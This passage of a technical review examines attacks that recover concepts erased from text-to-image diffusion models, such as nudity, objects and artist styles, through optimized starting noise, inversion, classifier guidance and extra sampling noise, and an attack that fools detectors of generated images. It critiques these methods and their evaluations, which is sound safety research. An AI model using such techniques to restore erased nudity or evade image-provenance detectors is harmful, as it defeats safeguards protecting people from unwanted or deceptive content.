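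It is also unclear how much the search was needed. Liu and colleagues chose five objects that fail easily, such as umbrellas and basketballs, and found that 2.7% of the ordinary images Stable Diffusion 2.1 generated for them showed something unrelated to the prompt. SAGE makes up to 500 updates, and at that rate 500 random draws would almost certainly include a failure. The rate is probably lower for the 20 objects in the main test, but Liu and colleagues compared the noise search only with another gradient method, not with random draws.

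In a side experiment closer to concept recovery, Liu and colleagues gave the search a target category. It found distorted images that people could not make sense of, but that both a standard and a robust vision transformer assigned to that category with high confidence. In one image, they noticed a white texture with black spots, a distinctive feature of Dalmatians. They do not report how often this happened, but the experiment shows that optimized noise can lead a classifier to assign an image to a category that people cannot recognize in it.

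### Testing whether the noise is ordinary

The outlier column in the table depends on three checks. Liu and colleagues counted a noise array as an outlier if its mean exceeded 0.05, if its variance exceeded 1.05, or if it failed the Shapiro–Wilk test for a normal distribution. This test sorts the numbers and measures how well they match a sorted normal sample:

$$W = \frac{\big(\sum_i a_i\, z_{(i)}\big)^2}{\sum_i (z_i - \bar z)^2}$$

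Here $z_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest number, $\bar z$ is the mean, and the $a_i$ are constants calculated from the normal distribution. $W$ is close to 1 for normal data. Adding a constant to every number or scaling them all doesn't change $W$, so the mean and variance need separate checks. An array failed if its p-value was below 0.05. About 5% of arrays drawn from a normal distribution would also fail, so SAGE's 12.7% failure rate is closer to that of ordinary noise than it looks.

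The variance check limits the perturbation much more tightly than the bound of ±1 does. If $d$ is unrelated to $z_T$, it adds its mean square to the variance, so the total stays below 1.05 only if the typical entry of $d$ is below about 0.22 in magnitude. The noises that passed must have moved much less than the search allowed, unless the perturbation partly cancelled the original noise. A search that needs hundreds of updates is more likely to exceed this limit, which may be why so many noises from plain gradient descent were outliers.

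These checks can miss a lot, partly because the thresholds are wide for such large arrays. The mean of a random draw of 16,384 numbers has a standard deviation of only 0.008, so a mean of 0.04 would pass even though it would occur by chance less than once in a million draws. Common software also gives reliable Shapiro–Wilk p-values only up to about 5,000 numbers.

The most serious gap is that none of the three checks depends on where the numbers are in the array. Moving all the largest values of a random draw into one corner would leave the mean, the variance and $W$ unchanged. A test of spatial frequencies would reveal such a pattern, because no frequency should dominate in genuine noise. The penalty in *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models* would miss it, because it shuffles the numbers first, which breaks up any spatial arrangement. It would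 be better to test finished noise with the numbers in their original places.

Newer methods build the check into the optimization. *Gradient Preconditioning for Efficient and Reliable Reward-Guided Generation* (2026) replaces the penalty with strict limits on blocks of frequencies. An exact formula moves any array to the nearest one that satisfies these limits. *NoiseTilt* (2026) points out that penalties can't guarantee the properties they encourage, and that strict limits distort noise that was already fine.

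As in the linear example, noise can pass every such test even if the optimizer has tuned it to a classifier. Ordinary-looking noise can also produce an image that doesn't match the prompt. In *MIRA*, Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) asked Stable Diffusion 1.5 for an image of a fly and optimized the noise for aesthetic quality, using the probability penalty of Tang and colleagues. The aesthetic score rose, but the image no longer showed a fly. Zhai and colleagues also prove that two nearby noise arrays can lead to very different distributions of images, so a small change to the noise can change the picture a lot.

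### Fooling a detector of generated images

SAGE needed people to determine which failures were genuine. *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by attacking a classifier that detects whether an image is a photograph or generated. Every image in the attack came from Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the detector was wrong whenever it classified one as real.

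The generator, prompt and detector stayed fixed during each attempt. The prompts asked for a photo of each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories. Each attempt started from random noise. The program made an image in 35 sampler steps, then backpropagated the detector's error through the preprocessing, the decoder and the sampler to the starting noise. It repeated this up to 100 times, stopping as soon as the detector's probability that the image was generated fell below 50%. The program also imitated the rounding that happens when an image is saved, so that the attack would not depend on differences that saving would erase. It did not penalize unlikely noise.

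Zhou and colleagues attacked two detectors, a ResNet-50 and a linear classifier on top of CLIP's image features. Before the attack, these correctly classified 99.3% and 95.9% of a standard test set of real photographs and Stable Diffusion 1.4 images. The attack eventually succeeded six times for each of the 1,000 prompts, but this includes retries with new seeds after failures. Two smaller tests give a better estimate of the success rate. For a prompt asking for a cat, 82% of seeds (164 of 200) succeeded within 50 updates. In a test on 100 categories, the rate was 75%. Many attacks needed only about ten updates.

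The images still matched their prompts after optimization, with an average CLIP score of 28.18, compared with 28.05 before. One of the detectors used CLIP's own image features, so its classification could change while CLIP's measure of the content barely did. A tester could not have detected this change from the CLIP scores alone.

Zhou and colleagues also looked for a difference between the original and optimized noises by projecting them into three dimensions with t-SNE, a method designed to keep similar points together. The two groups were thoroughly mixed. They take this as evidence that the attack works through small changes from many different starting points, which fits the low number of updates. But the plot could not have revealed a shared shift of moderate size. Two random draws of 16,384 numbers are about 181 apart. If the optimizer had moved every noise by 20 in the same direction,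 far more than chance would produce, the distance between an original noise and another draw's optimized noise would have grown only to about 182.

The proposed explanation for the attack is that detectors learn shortcuts from patterns that the starting noise leaves in the image. The attack alone doesn't prove this, since optimization can fool most classifiers, but retraining provides better evidence. Retraining the CLIP detector with the 6,000 successful attack images added to its training data raised its average accuracy across eight image generators from 79.2% to 94.6%. Training on images with ordinary pixel-level attacks raised it to 83.5% at most. Attacks through the starting noise also succeeded less often against the retrained detector, 25% of the time instead of 75%.

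Telling real images from generated ones depends on faint traces, which are presumably easier to alter than the presence of a parachute, so the success rates do not transfer directly to concept detectors. But the experiment shows that a gradient passed through a full sampler can change a classifier's output without changing what the image shows. Dou and colleagues got a similar result with a ResNet-50 object classifier.

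*DiG-IN* (2023) reports the opposite tendency. Its experiments also optimized diffusion images against classifiers, but mostly produced meaningful changes that a person would notice. It attributes this to diffusion models' tendency to remove adversarial noise, which other researchers have used them to do. Even so, classifying random crops of each image with added noise helped, because it kept any single fine detail from determining the score. The results may differ partly because the experiments had different goals. Zhou and colleagues stopped as soon as the classifier's prediction changed, and Dou and colleagues allowed only tiny changes to the noise. Both choices favour images that look the same as before. A tester who keeps optimizing, with crops and added noise, has a better chance of getting a visible object, but still has to check that one appears.

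### Choosing a separate judge

An experiment on an erased model should not use the same classifier to supply the gradient and to judge whether the attack succeeded. Otherwise, the attack success rate counts images that merely trigger the parachute detector along with images that visibly contain a parachute. The results for plain gradient descent on Stable Diffusion 2.1 show how much the two groups can differ in size.

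Changing the judge can even reverse a comparison between methods. MIRA limits how far the optimized images can move from the model's usual output, and it reached lower aesthetic scores than the method of Tang and colleagues. Yet in a study with 100 participants, Zhai and colleagues found that people preferred its images in 80.3% of comparisons. GPT-4o, a model that can answer questions about images, preferred them in 80.0% of comparisons on a similar test. (MIRA's own remedy would not suit concept recovery, which deliberately looks for images that the erased model does not usually make.)

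Human raters are the most reliable judges for objects and art styles. They should not know which images come from optimized noise, and the set should include ordinary images with and without the concept. Asking what an image shows is better than asking whether it contains a parachute, because the second question encourages people to find one in a vague shape. The same applies to a model such as GPT-4o, which is much cheaper for thousands of images. The agreement with people in the MIRA study is encouraging, although that study measured preferences, not the presence of an object.

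Another option is a classifier that played no part in the optimization. Tang and colleagues did something similar with image-quality scores. When they optimized an aesthetic score without their penalty on the noise, that score rose but the two others they used as a test fell. The second classifier needs to work differently from the first. In SAGE's ablation, a vision transformer, an object detector and a robust classifier together still produced 27 false or unconfirmed failures in 40 runs, so another ResNet-50 trained on the same photographs would be a weak safeguard. An edge-based classifier is a good choice for parachutes but useless for Van Gogh's style, because it discards the colour and texture that define it.

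A CLIP score against the concept's name is a reasonable extra check if the optimization did not use CLIP. A tester can also crop the image, blur it slightly and run the detector again. The detector should usually still find a visible parachute, but it will often miss a pattern that depends on fine detail. The tester should apply any such check only after the search has ended, because using its score to choose among several attempts would make it part of the optimization.

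## Experiments on erased models: matching the original model's predictions

IVO (Initial Latent Variable Optimization) optimizes the starting noise of an erased model without a classifier, so the optimization cannot exploit a classifier's errors. It uses the original model's prediction as a guide, which is that model's estimate of the noise in a latent. Li and colleagues released the method in February 2026 and revised the paper in May. In November, they used it again in a paper that also proposes a new way to erase concepts. Both the loss function and the argument for why the method works changed over that period.

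### Starting from a photograph

The first stage takes a reference image, such as a photograph of a parachute, and inverts it. The encoder turns the photograph into a latent $z_0$, and the program then runs DDIM backwards. Solving the DDIM update for the noisier latent gives

$$z_t = \sqrt{\frac{\alpha_t}{\alpha_{t-1}}}\,\big(z_{t-1} + b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, q, t)\big)$$

Here $b_t$ is the coefficient from the formula for $J_t$, and $q$ is a written description of the photograph. The right-hand side depends on the network's prediction for $z_t$, but $z_t$ is the unknown. Standard inversion uses the prediction for $z_{t-1}$ instead, because neighbouring latents are similar. This adds a small error at each step, and *TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that these errors grow when the prompt is empty. A rough inversion is enough for IVO, which uses it only as a starting point.

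The inversion runs on the original model, so it finds noise from which that model would roughly reproduce the photograph. The tester has therefore supplied a picture of a parachute before any optimization begins.

### One prediction instead of a whole image

In the second stage, the program adjusts the inverted noise. Let $z^{(k)}$ be the noise after $k$ updates and $c$ the prompt. In the November version, the loss is

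$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \tilde p_c - p_c \rVert^2 + \lVert \tilde p_c - p_\varnothing \rVert^2$$

$\tilde p_c$ is the erased model's prediction for $z^{(k)}$ with the prompt, and $p_c$ is the original model's prediction for the same noise and prompt. Reducing the first term brings these two predictions closer together. The second term, the semantic anchor, uses $p_\varnothing$, the original model's prediction for the inverted noise $z^{(0)}$ with an empty prompt. Without a prompt, this prediction mostly reflects the information about the photograph that remains in the noise, so the anchor makes the optimization less likely to drift toward unrelated content.

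All three predictions use the same time $t$, fixed at 60% of the way through sampling. The loss doesn't require a finished image or a classifier, and its gradient doesn't pass through the sampler. By the usual rule of thumb, an update takes about as much compute as six network evaluations, compared with about 400 for the full gradient through 50 guided steps. Li and colleagues report that an attack on a Stable Diffusion 1 model fits in 15 GB of memory.

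The November version still uses a detector to select the final image. For each prompt, it starts from five reference images and makes five updates from each. It generates an image before the first update and after every update, which gives 30 candidates. The attack keeps the candidate with the highest CLIP score among those in which the detector finds the concept. It therefore succeeds if the detector finds the concept in any of the 30 images, including the five generated from inverted noise before any updates. With 50 guided steps per image, generating the candidates takes 3,000 evaluations, while all 25 updates together take about 150.

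A little algebra makes the combined effect of the two terms clearer:

$$\mathcal{L} = 2\,\Big\lVert \tilde p_c - \frac{p_c + p_\varnothing}{2} \Big\rVert^2 + \frac12\,\lVert p_c - p_\varnothing \rVert^2$$

The first part of the loss is smallest when the erased model's prediction lies halfway between the original model's predictions with and without the prompt. If the noise has not moved far, this restores half the usual effect of the word "parachute", like halving the guidance scale. ESD trains the model to predict on the opposite side of $p_\varnothing$, so reaching the midpoint would reverse the erasure at that step. The second part shrinks when the prompt has less effect on the original model, which does not help produce a parachute. The two models can also agree at noise where the prompt barely affects either of them. A low loss therefore does not guarantee a parachute, and the result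 depends heavily on where the search starts.

The February version compared the same kinds of predictions but measured the gaps differently. It used cosine distance, which ignores the size of a prediction, for the agreement between the models, and the sum of absolute differences for the anchor. It described the anchor only as the original model's prediction for the latent with an empty prompt, whereas the November equations always evaluate it at the inverted noise. An anchor recomputed after every update would change with the noise and constrain it less.

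The November equations are also odd in that the network receives the starting noise with a time label from much later in sampling. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, $\alpha_t$ is about 0.42 at that point, so an ordinary latent there contains a good part of the image. The starting noise has an $\alpha_t$ of about 0.005. The loss therefore compares the two models on a kind of input that neither receives during sampling. Running the sampler up to step $t$ first would give the right input, but the gradient would then have to pass back through all those steps, which IVO is designed to avoid.

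### What the derivation assumes

The February derivation starts from the aim that both models should assign the same probability to a finished latent. It then states that this probability is proportional to the expected denoising error:

$$p_\theta(z_0 \mid c) \propto \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) \rVert^2$$

Taken literally, this gives the highest probability to the images that the model denoises worst. In the standard result, a weighted sum of such errors bounds the negative logarithm of the probability, so a low error goes with a high probability. The next step replaces the average over all times with the error at a single time, which is presented as an upper bound. But no term in the sum is negative, so a single term can only be a lower bound on the sum, and making it small doesn't limit the other terms.

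The May revision relies on a bound on the divergence between the two models. The usual bound of this kind is

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{orig}} \,\Vert\, p_{\text{erased}}\big) \le \sum_t \lambda_t\; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon_{\text{orig}}(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\text{erased}}(z_t, c, t) \rVert^2$$

where the $\lambda_t$ are positive weights and the expectation is over latents that the original model produces. This is sound mathematics, and it explains why matching predictions is a sensible aim. It requires a sampler that adds fresh noise at every step, with the same variance in both models. As that variance goes to zero, the weights grow without limit, so the bound is useless for deterministic DDIM. It also concerns averages over random starting noise, whereas IVO looks for one particular noise array.

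A bound for the deterministic case is easy to derive. Suppose both models start from the same noise. Let $\delta_t$ be the gap between their guided predictions at the original model's latent, and let $K_s$ be the most that step $s$ of the erased model can stretch a difference between two latents. Then

$$\lVert z_0^{\text{erased}} - z_0^{\text{orig}} \rVert \le \sum_t \Big(\prod_{s<t} K_s\Big)\, b_t\, \delta_t$$

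If the right-hand side is small and the original model draws a parachute from this noise, the erased model must draw nearly the same picture. IVO would need this guarantee, but it depends on the gap between the two models' predictions at every step. Early gaps can matter most, because all the later steps may enlarge them. Guidance makes the condition harder to meet, since it multiplies any gap between the prompted predictions by the guidance scale, often 7.5.

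Using one middle step is therefore a heuristic. The May revision treats the middle of sampling as especially important but cites no source for this. In February, Li and colleagues explained that early steps determine an image's overall content and later steps its local detail, and that optimizing over too many steps badly damaged the image. The choice of step made little difference in the November tests, where the success rate stayed between 90% and 95% at every position tried, although the first of these points would seem to favour an early step for something as large as a parachute.

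The claim that inversion saves updates depends on different assumptions. In February the argument was geometric: images of the concept form a peak of high probability, inversion lands on its slope, and random noise usually lands far away. In May this became a convergence theorem. Standard results for gradient descent show what such a theorem needs. If the loss is bowl-shaped around a solution, reaching a distance $\delta$ from it takes at most about

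$$k = 2\kappa \log\frac{D_0}{\delta}$$

updates, where $D_0$ is the starting distance and $\kappa$ is the ratio of the bowl's greatest curvature to its least. A closer start does help, but only logarithmically. Halving $D_0$ saves about $1.4\kappa$ updates however far away the search began. The formula also assumes that the inverted noise and the random noise both start inside the same bowl, which is doubtful for a neural network in 16,384 dimensions. And the inverted noise has to be nearer to a solution for the erased model. Inversion on the original model doesn't ensure this, because erasure may have moved the solutions.

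The measurements support the claim better than the theory does. In the February nudity tests, successful attacks took an average of 5.7 updates when they started from an inverted reference image and 14.4 when they started from random noise. The difference was smaller for violent images, at 4.1 versus 5.7. The November paper omits the divergence bound and the convergence theorem, and justifies the method by its results.

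### Success rates

The natural baselines are attacks that change the prompt and leave the noise random. The main one, UnlearnDiffAtk, adds a few tokens to the front of the prompt and optimizes them. The table gives success rates from the first two versions of the paper, averaged over several erasure methods.

| Concept | IVO, May | UnlearnDiffAtk, May | IVO, February | UnlearnDiffAtk, February |
|---|---|---|---|---|
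| Nudity | 79.6% | 59.8% | 79.8% | 54.0% |
| Parachute | 87.7% | 49.0% | 83.2% | 10.0% |
| Van Gogh style | 91.8% | 10.5% | 69.4% | 14.9% |

IVO is ahead in every row. On Van Gogh's style, the best prompt attack in May was Ring-A-Bell, which builds prompts from a representation of the concept, but it reached only 17.3%. The size of IVO's lead is much less certain. UnlearnDiffAtk's average on parachutes rose from 10% in February to 49% in May. (The February paper gives this average as 7.1%, but its five rows average 10.0%.) The two versions tested different sets of erasure methods, which could explain part of the change.

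In February, the baseline UnlearnDiffAtk never brought back garbage trucks after AdvUnlearn had erased them. In May it succeeded every time, while IVO succeeded 32% of the time. UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate went from 0% to 100% on the same concept and erasure method, so it must depend heavily on how someone runs the attack.

The results also depend on the choice of prompts. The February nudity figures come from 50 prompts for which the original model had generated nudity in ten out of ten images. On another set of 118 prompts, IVO averaged 58.5% and UnlearnDiffAtk 30.1%. For each object and style, Li and colleagues wrote 50 prompts by combining colours, shapes and settings, such as "A red parachute with white dots".

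Averages over erasure methods also hide large differences. The February results for IVO were:

| Erasure method | Parachute | Van Gogh style | Tench | Garbage truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMN | 100% | 74% | 100% | 58% |
| SPM | 96% | 80% | 88% | 86% |
| ESD | 98% | 56% | 42% | 40% |
| AdvUnlearn | 60% | 64% | 4% | 20% |

FMN, which weakens the network's attention to a concept, and SPM, which adds small trained adapters, erase concepts only weakly. In the November tests, which used different prompts, FMN left a recognizable parachute in 52.5% of images without any attack, and SPM did so in 27%. Bringing the parachute back in nearly every attempt is therefore unsurprising for these models when the tester can keep the best of several images. The result for ESD is more impressive because that model produced the erased concept much less often without an attack.

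IVO does much worse on the tench, a freshwater fish. In May it averaged 43.0%, with only 2% against both AdvUnlearn and SalUn. On 50 prompts, 2% is a single image, which could be a false detection. Part of the gap may come from the detector or the original model, since the detector recognized a tench in only 68% of the original model's November images, but most of the gap remains unexplained.

IVO may struggle against AdvUnlearn because it keeps the prompt fixed, and the prompt still passes through the text encoder that AdvUnlearn altered. If the resulting vectors no longer contain information about a tench, the starting noise alone has to produce the fish. UnlearnDiffAtk can search for words that the encoder still handles as it did before, which may be how it recovered garbage trucks where IVO mostly failed.

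This case also limits what a tester can conclude from a failed attack. AdvUnlearn doesn't change the denoising network, which can still draw a tench when reconnected to the original text encoder. IVO's 2% is therefore no evidence that the network has lost this ability. SalUn changes the network's own weights, so the same 2% could mean either that it removed much more of the ability to draw a tench or only that the search failed again.

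### Whether the knowledge is intact

In the February and May versions, Li and colleagues made the strong claim that erasure breaks part of the mapping that connects words to a concept but leaves the model's knowledge of the concept, such as its shapes and textures, intact. They call this remaining knowledge "dormant memories" and say the right starting noise can reactivate it. They reason that if the knowledge were gone, every attack would fail, and since attacks often succeed, it must still be there.

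The argument supports only a weaker conclusion, that a successful attack shows at least some useful knowledge remains in the weights, provided that the tester did not supply it. A model could lose most of what it knew about parachutes and still draw a crude one when the noise already suggests its outline. A result for one erasure method also doesn't carry over to others. The knowledge very probably survives UCE, which edits only how the network reads the text, but ESD and SalUn also change many other weights.

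Other researchers hold similar views. *LURE* (2026) describes erasure as disrupting the mapping between textual concepts and their latent distributions. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) says more cautiously that erasure may block the usual route to a concept without fully removing the concept. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) fine-tunes erased models with DreamBooth, which trains a model to connect a rare word with the subject of some sample images. The erased concepts return, and the paper infers that their representations were largely intact. But the sample images show the erased concept, so the model may have relearned it from them.

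In the November paper, Li and colleagues trained small additions to the attention layers of several erased models on 2,000 images in Van Gogh's style. After 100 training steps, the detector missed the style in only 1.5% to 18.5% of images from models erased by ESD, SPM, UCE and a pruning method. For AdvUnlearn it still missed the style in 72.5% of images, down from 92%. Slow relearning is therefore not evidence that the knowledge is gone, because AdvUnlearn is the one method in the group whose denoising network certainly still has the style. The experiment seems to measure how hard it is to reconnect the prompt to the style.

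#### Discrepancy and leaks

The other main argument for dormant knowledge comes from a correlation. Li and colleagues ran the original model and various erased models on more than 500 prompts. At each sampling step they recorded the mean and variance of the predicted noise, averaged over the prompts. They then measured how far each erased model's curve lay from the original's with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two sets of values $a$ and $b$:

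$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(a,a')] + \mathbb{E}[k(b,b')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,b)]$$

The function $k$ scores how similar two values are, and the MMD is zero when the two sets have the same distribution. Models with a larger MMD showed nudity less often. FMN had an MMD of 0.12 and a leak rate of 85.1%, while AdvUnlearn had an MMD of 5.16 and a leak rate of 8.65%. The correlation between MMD and leak rate is about −0.97 across the eight pairs in the paper's two figures.

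This relationship is strong and could help a developer estimate the strength of an erasure without a detector, but we would expect it under almost any theory. A model that erasure has barely changed will make nearly the same predictions as before and leak nearly as much. A model will make different predictions and leak less whether it has truly lost the concept or only the connection from the words to the concept, so the correlation can't distinguish these two cases. Means and variances carry little information about what an image shows, so general damage to the model could also raise the discrepancy.

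A comparison between models also doesn't show that reducing the discrepancy at one noise array will bring a concept back. A more direct test would run a single erased model on many random noises and check whether parachutes appear more often where its predictions are closest to the original model's. That would test the idea behind IVO's loss, though it wouldn't show how much knowledge remains.

#### Evidence from other probes

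Before IVO, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues tested nine erasure methods by inversion alone in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024). They inverted images of each erased concept on the erased model, then ran the sampler forward from the resulting noises. The models, including those erased by AdvUnlearn and SalUn, reproduced the images well, with an average signal-to-noise ratio of at least 25 decibels. The noises were also about as likely under the normal distribution as those inverted from ordinary images, which Rusanovsky and colleagues take as evidence that the models had not forgotten the concepts.

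The likelihoods are weak evidence, because the likelihood of an array under this distribution depends only on its length. The reconstructions have a more basic problem. Xiang and colleagues found that unconstrained inversion can make even a randomly initialized diffusion model, which has learned nothing, reproduce an image of the target concept, so a faithful reconstruction can come from the noise. IVO is less exposed to this objection because it inverts on the original model and then has a different model generate an image for a new prompt, but it still starts from a photograph. Replacing the inverted photograph with random starting noise lowered IVO's success rate against ESD from 95.4% to 60.8% in the November tests, so the photograph helps a lot but is not always necessary.

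Li and colleagues also tried IVO on F Lite, a model whose developers had kept nudity out of the training data, and IVO never succeeded. This is their best evidence that the optimization does not create a concept that the model never learned, although it covers only one concept and one model with a different architecture.

Probing inside the network gives much less uniform results. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran the original model on pairs of prompts that differed only in the concept, such as "cat" and "dog". They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into a small number of active features, to find which features responded to the concept and which of these responses had weakened after erasure. They then added the missing responses back while the erased model generated images, without changing its weights or the prompt.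 They used the same additions for every prompt and tested them on scenes they had not used to choose them.

Adding a few dozen features restored bicycles in every test image for four of the five erasure methods they audited on that concept. Random features of the same strength usually restored almost nothing. Van Gogh's style returned in only 12% of images after ESD-x, 15% after UCE and none after ESD-u, although IVO had its best results on this concept in May. The difference may come from the detectors, since the usual artist classifier is lenient, while even the original model passed Shi and colleagues' stricter cutoff only 68% of the time. A style may also be spread over too many features for a few dozen to restore. However, Seurat's style returned in 94% of images after ESD-x, so results vary between styles.

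Shi and colleagues interpret recoveries more cautiously than Li and colleagues. They acknowledge that the erased model may be assembling the concept from information they supplied, since the added values come from the original model. Some of their successes showed only a texture or a part of the object. The same caution applies to IVO, which takes its inverted noise and its target predictions from the original model.

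Erasure methods also differ in how well they resist searches for text that restores a concept. Lu and colleagues found that, like STEREO, gradient ascent and a method that subtracts a learned change from the weights resisted both of their searches. The more robust models also tended to do worse on unrelated concepts, which fits the idea that they had lost some general ability along with the target. But in February, IVO brought back Van Gogh's style for 34% of prompts after STEREO, in a test where both prompt attacks failed every time. Resistance to text searches is therefore not enough to show that a concept is gone.

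By November, Li and colleagues had dropped the claim that the knowledge survives intact. They instead describe IVO as exposing a blind spot in how researchers test erasure, a claim their results support much better.

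## Experiments on erased models: classifier gradients and extra noise during sampling

IVO optimizes the starting noise before sampling, then runs the erased model normally. Lu and colleagues instead drew the starting noise at random and intervened during sampling. One of their probes uses a classifier to push each intermediate latent towards the erased concept. Another adds more random noise than usual during sampling. Both use the ordinary prompt.

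The experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4, seven erasure methods and 13 concepts. The concepts were ten objects, such as parachute, church and tench, and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. The methods were ESD-x, ESD-u, UCE, STEREO, gradient ascent, Task Vector and RECE. Gradient ascent increases the model's training loss on 500 images of the concept. Task Vector fine-tunes a copy of the model to draw the concept better, then subtracts 1.75 times the resulting weight change from the original. RECE makes exact edits like UCE's, but repeats them to block text embeddings that still produce the concept.

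### Steering each step with a classifier

The classifier $f(z_t, t)$ estimates the probability that a noisy latent contains the erased concept. At every sampling step, the program moves the latent in the direction that raises this probability:

$$z_t \leftarrow z_t + s_{\text{clf}}\,\sigma_t\,\nabla_{z_t} \log f(z_t, t)$$

$s_{\text{clf}}$ sets the guidance strength, and $\sigma_t$ scales the guidance to the current noise level. Lu and colleagues trained the classifier on noisy latents, so it can score a latent directly without first estimating the finished image. They used seven noisy versions of each example and favoured the noisiest time steps. They tried 24 guidance strengths.

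Optimizing $z_T$ through the full sampler requires computing how changing the starting noise would affect the finished image. Classifier guidance only requires computing how to adjust the current latent slightly so that it looks more like a parachute. The gradient passes through the small classifier but not the denoising network, so a guided image needs about as many evaluations of the denoising network as an ordinary one.

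The drawback of classifier guidance is that it doesn't produce reusable starting noise. After an optimizer has tuned $z_T$, the erased model generates the final image by itself. With guidance, the classifier's gradients change the latent throughout sampling, so it follows a path the model would not have taken alone. The classifier also learned what the concept looks like from examples, so some of what appears in the image may come from them.

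### Sampling with extra noise

DDIM has a general form in which a parameter $\eta$ controls how much fresh noise the sampler adds. (It has nothing to do with the $\eta$ in ESD's training target.) Let $\hat z_0$ be the current estimate of the finished latent, $\xi_t$ fresh random noise, and $\tau_t$ the standard deviation of the fresh noise when $\eta = 1$. The update is

$$z_{t-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat z_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}-\eta^2\tau_t^2}\;\hat\epsilon_t + \eta\,\tau_t\,\xi_t$$

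Setting $\eta = 0$ gives the deterministic sampler. Setting $\eta = 1$ gives DDPM, the older random sampler. The last two terms always contribute a total variance of $1-\alpha_{t-1}$, which is the right amount of noise for the next step. If $\eta$ goes much above 1, the number under the square root becomes negative near the end of sampling. Lu and colleagues avoid this by taking its absolute value:

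$$z_{t-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat z_0 + \sqrt{\big|1-\alpha_{t-1}-\eta\,\tau_t^2\big|}\;\hat\epsilon_t + \eta\,\tau_t\,\xi_t$$

This version has $\eta$ where the standard formula has $\eta^2$, so for most of the run the total variance is too large by $\eta(\eta-1)\tau_t^2$. At $\eta = 1.85$, the highest value they used, the latent has about a third too much noise after the first of 50 steps. Higher values made the images visibly noisy.

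Fresh noise at every step can move the latent into states that the erased model would normally avoid. If the latent begins to resemble a church, the network may finish the church. In another test that supports this idea, the original model ran the first few of 50 steps and the UCE model ran the rest. The detector found the erased concept in 42.7% of images when the original model ran five steps, and in 62.1% when it ran ten.

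The paper also sketches a proof that added noise gives the concept a positive probability of returning, but the result is too weak to be useful. That probability can be far too small to matter, and the proof gives no reason to prefer $\eta > 1$ to $\eta = 1$. The proof assumes that some knowledge of the concept remains and that deterministic sampling never produces the concept, although six of the seven erased models sometimes did produce it this way. It also relies on a theorem that a random path can come close to any state, which would be equally true of a network with random weights.

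### Recovery rates

The table gives the share of images in which the detector found the erased concept, averaged over concepts. Textual Inversion and UnlearnDiffAtk are the two text searches.

| Erasure method | No probe | Textual Inversion | UnlearnDiffAtk | Extra noise | Classifier guidance | Guidance and extra noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 21.9% | 45.6% | 75.6% |
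| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 21.0% | 30.7% | 47.8% | 73.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 13.0% | 33.3% | 36.7% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 11.0% | 30.2% | 35.1% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 1.1% | 5.8% | 20.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 2.7% | 3.7% | 4.1% |

Classifier guidance revealed the most about Task Vector, which had looked thoroughly erased under both text searches. Guidance brought the concept back in 30.2% of images. On STEREO, neither guidance nor extra noise worked well alone, but combining them brought the concept back in 20.3% of images, about three times the rate of the better text search. No method worked well on the model erased with gradient ascent. The combination may have done better partly because it tries several noise levels at several guidance strengths, which gives each prompt more chances to succeed.

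If the classifier could draw the concept by itself, it should have succeeded on every model. Its success rate was only 3.7% on the model erased with gradient ascent, which suggests that the erased model has to contribute a good deal. General damage to that model could also explain the low rate, since it drew unrelated concepts recognizably in only 52.2% of images, compared with 75.0% for UCE. But it drew those concepts about 70% as often as UCE and recovered the erased concept only about a twelfth as often, so damage would explain the result only if it was much worse around the erased concept.

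False detections are less of a concern here than when the same classifier guides sampling and evaluates the results, because the guiding classifier works on latents and a separate ResNet-50 checks the finished images for objects. They are still possible, though. *EGLOCE* (2026), which optimizes latents to keep a concept out of an image, reports that subtle changes can lower a CLIP-based score without visibly changing the picture. Lu and colleagues also describe their ResNet-50 as trained on Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with ten categories. Such a classifier has to assign even an unrelated image to one of the ten, although the near-zero rates for STEREO suggest that this rarely produced false detections.

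#### How much the extra noise contributed

The extra-noise results come from 24 images per prompt, covering six values of $\eta$ from 1.0 to 1.85 and four small scalings of the fresh noise. Only the image that CLIP judged the best match for the prompt counted, whereas the results without a probe involved no such selection. If every prompt had UCE's average leak rate of 4.4%, the detector would find the concept in at least one of 24 ordinary images for about two thirds of prompts, far more than the 21.9% that the probe achieved. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the probe, because CLIP may not choose the image that the detector would accept, and leaks probably cluster in a few easy concepts. Still, the UCE result does not show that extra noise works better than generating more ordinary images.

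A comparison with ordinary random sampling is more useful:

| Erasure method | Deterministic, $\eta = 0$ | Ordinary random, $\eta = 1$ | Extra noise, best of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 13.8% | 27.7% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 20.6% | 30.7% |
| UCE | 4.4% | 18.3% | 21.9% |

A separate run with DDPM gave nearly the same rates as $\eta = 1$, as expected, because the two samplers are equivalent. Most of the increase for UCE therefore did not require exceeding the ordinary noise level, while for ESD-u, exceeding it doubled the rate. If the runs at $\eta = 1$ made only one image per prompt, retries could explain some or all of the remaining gains too. A fair test would make 24 images at $\eta = 1$ and choose among them in the same way.

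The CLIP scores can't settle the matter, because choosing the highest of 24 scores raises the average whatever the sampler does. For STEREO the average went from 19.6 to 24.6, while the detector found the concept in only 1.1% of the chosen images. The scores without a probe had a standard deviation of 2.3. The best of 24 draws from a normal distribution lies nearly two standard deviations above the mean, so selection alone could account for about 4.5 of the five points. (Some of that spread is between prompts, which retries don't affect.)

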